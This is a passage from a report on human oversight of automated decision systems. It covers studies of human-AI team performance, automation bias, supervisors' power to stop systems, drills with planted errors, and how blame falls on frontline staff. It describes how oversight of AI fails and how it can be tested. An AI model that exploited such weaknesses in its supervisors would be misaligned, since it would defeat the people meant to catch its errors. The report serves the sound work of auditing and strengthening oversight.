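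*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the overall loss disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023, but a later analysis suggests that newer systems had not solved the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new to the comparison. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments.

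In the newer studies, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. This fits the idea that a supervisor should check for context instead of rejudging every case. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that the association may not be causal.

A supervisor can be worth having even if average performance falls. In the worked example, the machine alone gets 9,980 of 10,000 actions right (99.8%), and with the supervisor 9,792 turn out right (97.9%). The supervisor prevents 12 of the 20 harmful actions, though most experiments would score the overall result as a loss. If each harmful action does 5,000 times as much damage as a needless stop, the total damage falls from 100,000 units to about 40,200.

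Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a biased one. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or biased. They therefore weren't filtering out the bias, though an auditor might mistake the 45% rejection rate for vigilance. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The EDPS adds that participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. These results may not apply to a single glaring error, because bias usually shows up as a pattern across many applicants.

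Other findings are mixed, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) acknowledges. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, cites child-welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. The researchers want the law to require tests of human oversight, which is reasonable given how much results depend on the task and the people.

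### Whether the supervisor can stop the action

A supervisor who spots an error also needs the authority and the means to stop it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Advisers also had too much work and no clear guidelines on when to intervene. A low override rate there could have meant that advisers were obeying their managers as easily as that the algorithm was accurate or that advisers weren't paying attention.

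Staff who have the power to intervene may also be under pressure not to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a computer compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

An inspector can check a supervisor's authority by asking to see it in the job description and asking when someone last used it. The EDPS checklist recommends a formal power to "stop the line", which means halting the whole system when someone suspects a wider fault. A power that nobody has used in three years may still be real, but it needs to be tested in a drill.

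The drill also tests the controls. It should be unannounced and take place on a night shift, with someone timing how long the supervisor takes to stop the system after deciding to do so. If a program sends 50 letters a minute and the supervisor needs four minutes to find a colleague with the right password, 200 more letters go out. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, automatic software pushed the plane's nose down. The pilots struggled to override it, which the EDPS attributes partly to inadequate training and poor information about how the software worked.

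Supervisors need protection because even a useful one will often be wrong. In the worked example, a manager who reprimanded the supervisor for every needless stop would issue about 17 reprimands for each error caught. The supervisor would soon learn to let everything through. It is fairer to judge people on their hit and false alarm rates over several months than on the consequences of one mistaken stop. An inspector can also check what happened to the last person who stopped something in good faith and was wrong.

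### Who takes the blame

Some critics think rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms and argued that people generally can't do what the policies ask of them. The promise of oversight still makes flawed algorithms look acceptable, and lets agencies and vendors blame frontline staff for the harm. In one of Green's examples, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

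Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. One way to produce the evidence is to plant errors and measure how many the supervisors catch. An agency whose supervisors caught 60% would have to defend the missed 40% openly. This approach suits a benefits office better than a navy, which can't publish the kinds of error its supervisors miss without helping an enemy.

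*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines how the person nearest to an accident can take the blame despite having had little control. Blaming that person protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Elish's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they switched off pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But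 the designers had given them misleading information, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

The crash in Tempe partly fits the same pattern, because only the safety driver faced charges, although Uber had done little to prevent inattention. The driver's own conduct still mattered, but a person who is partly at fault can be in a moral crumple zone if they take more of the blame than their control over events justifies.

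Supporters of human oversight can reply that someone still has to answer for the result. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the EU's AI Act, links oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. A person who is refused a loan can put their case to another person, who may listen, explain and change the decision. This is a good reason to involve people even where they catch only a modest share of the machine's errors.

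The director who chose the software, the staffing and the time per case should answer for the system, rather than whoever happens to be watching the screen. The director had much more control over how many errors got through, while a clerk who can't change the decision can offer an applicant little more than sympathy. If the director knew from tests that supervisors would miss 40% of errors, the misses were a foreseeable result of the director's choices. Naming the director keeps a human responsible without creating a moral crumple zone, in which a person with little control over a system takes the blame for its failures.

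The EDPS wants organisations to look for underlying causes instead of scapegoats. For instance, after a controller misses an alert, they should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. Such reviews can also spread responsibility so widely that nobody is accountable, which is a good reason to name the responsible person before the system starts.

### Signs that supervision is nominal

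Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but several together are a strong warning. Mitchell and colleagues suggest the two signs about review times and requests for information.

- Nobody has measured how many planted errors the supervisor catches.
- Review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, or complex cases take no longer than simple ones.
- The supervisor never asks for more information, even when the stakes are high.
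- Performance targets count the cases processed but not the errors caught.
- The supervisor needs a manager's consent to stop an action, or has never practised using the stop control.
- Someone who stopped a sound action in good faith was worse off for it.
- After a failure, the organisation disciplines or retrains the supervisor and leaves the system as it was.
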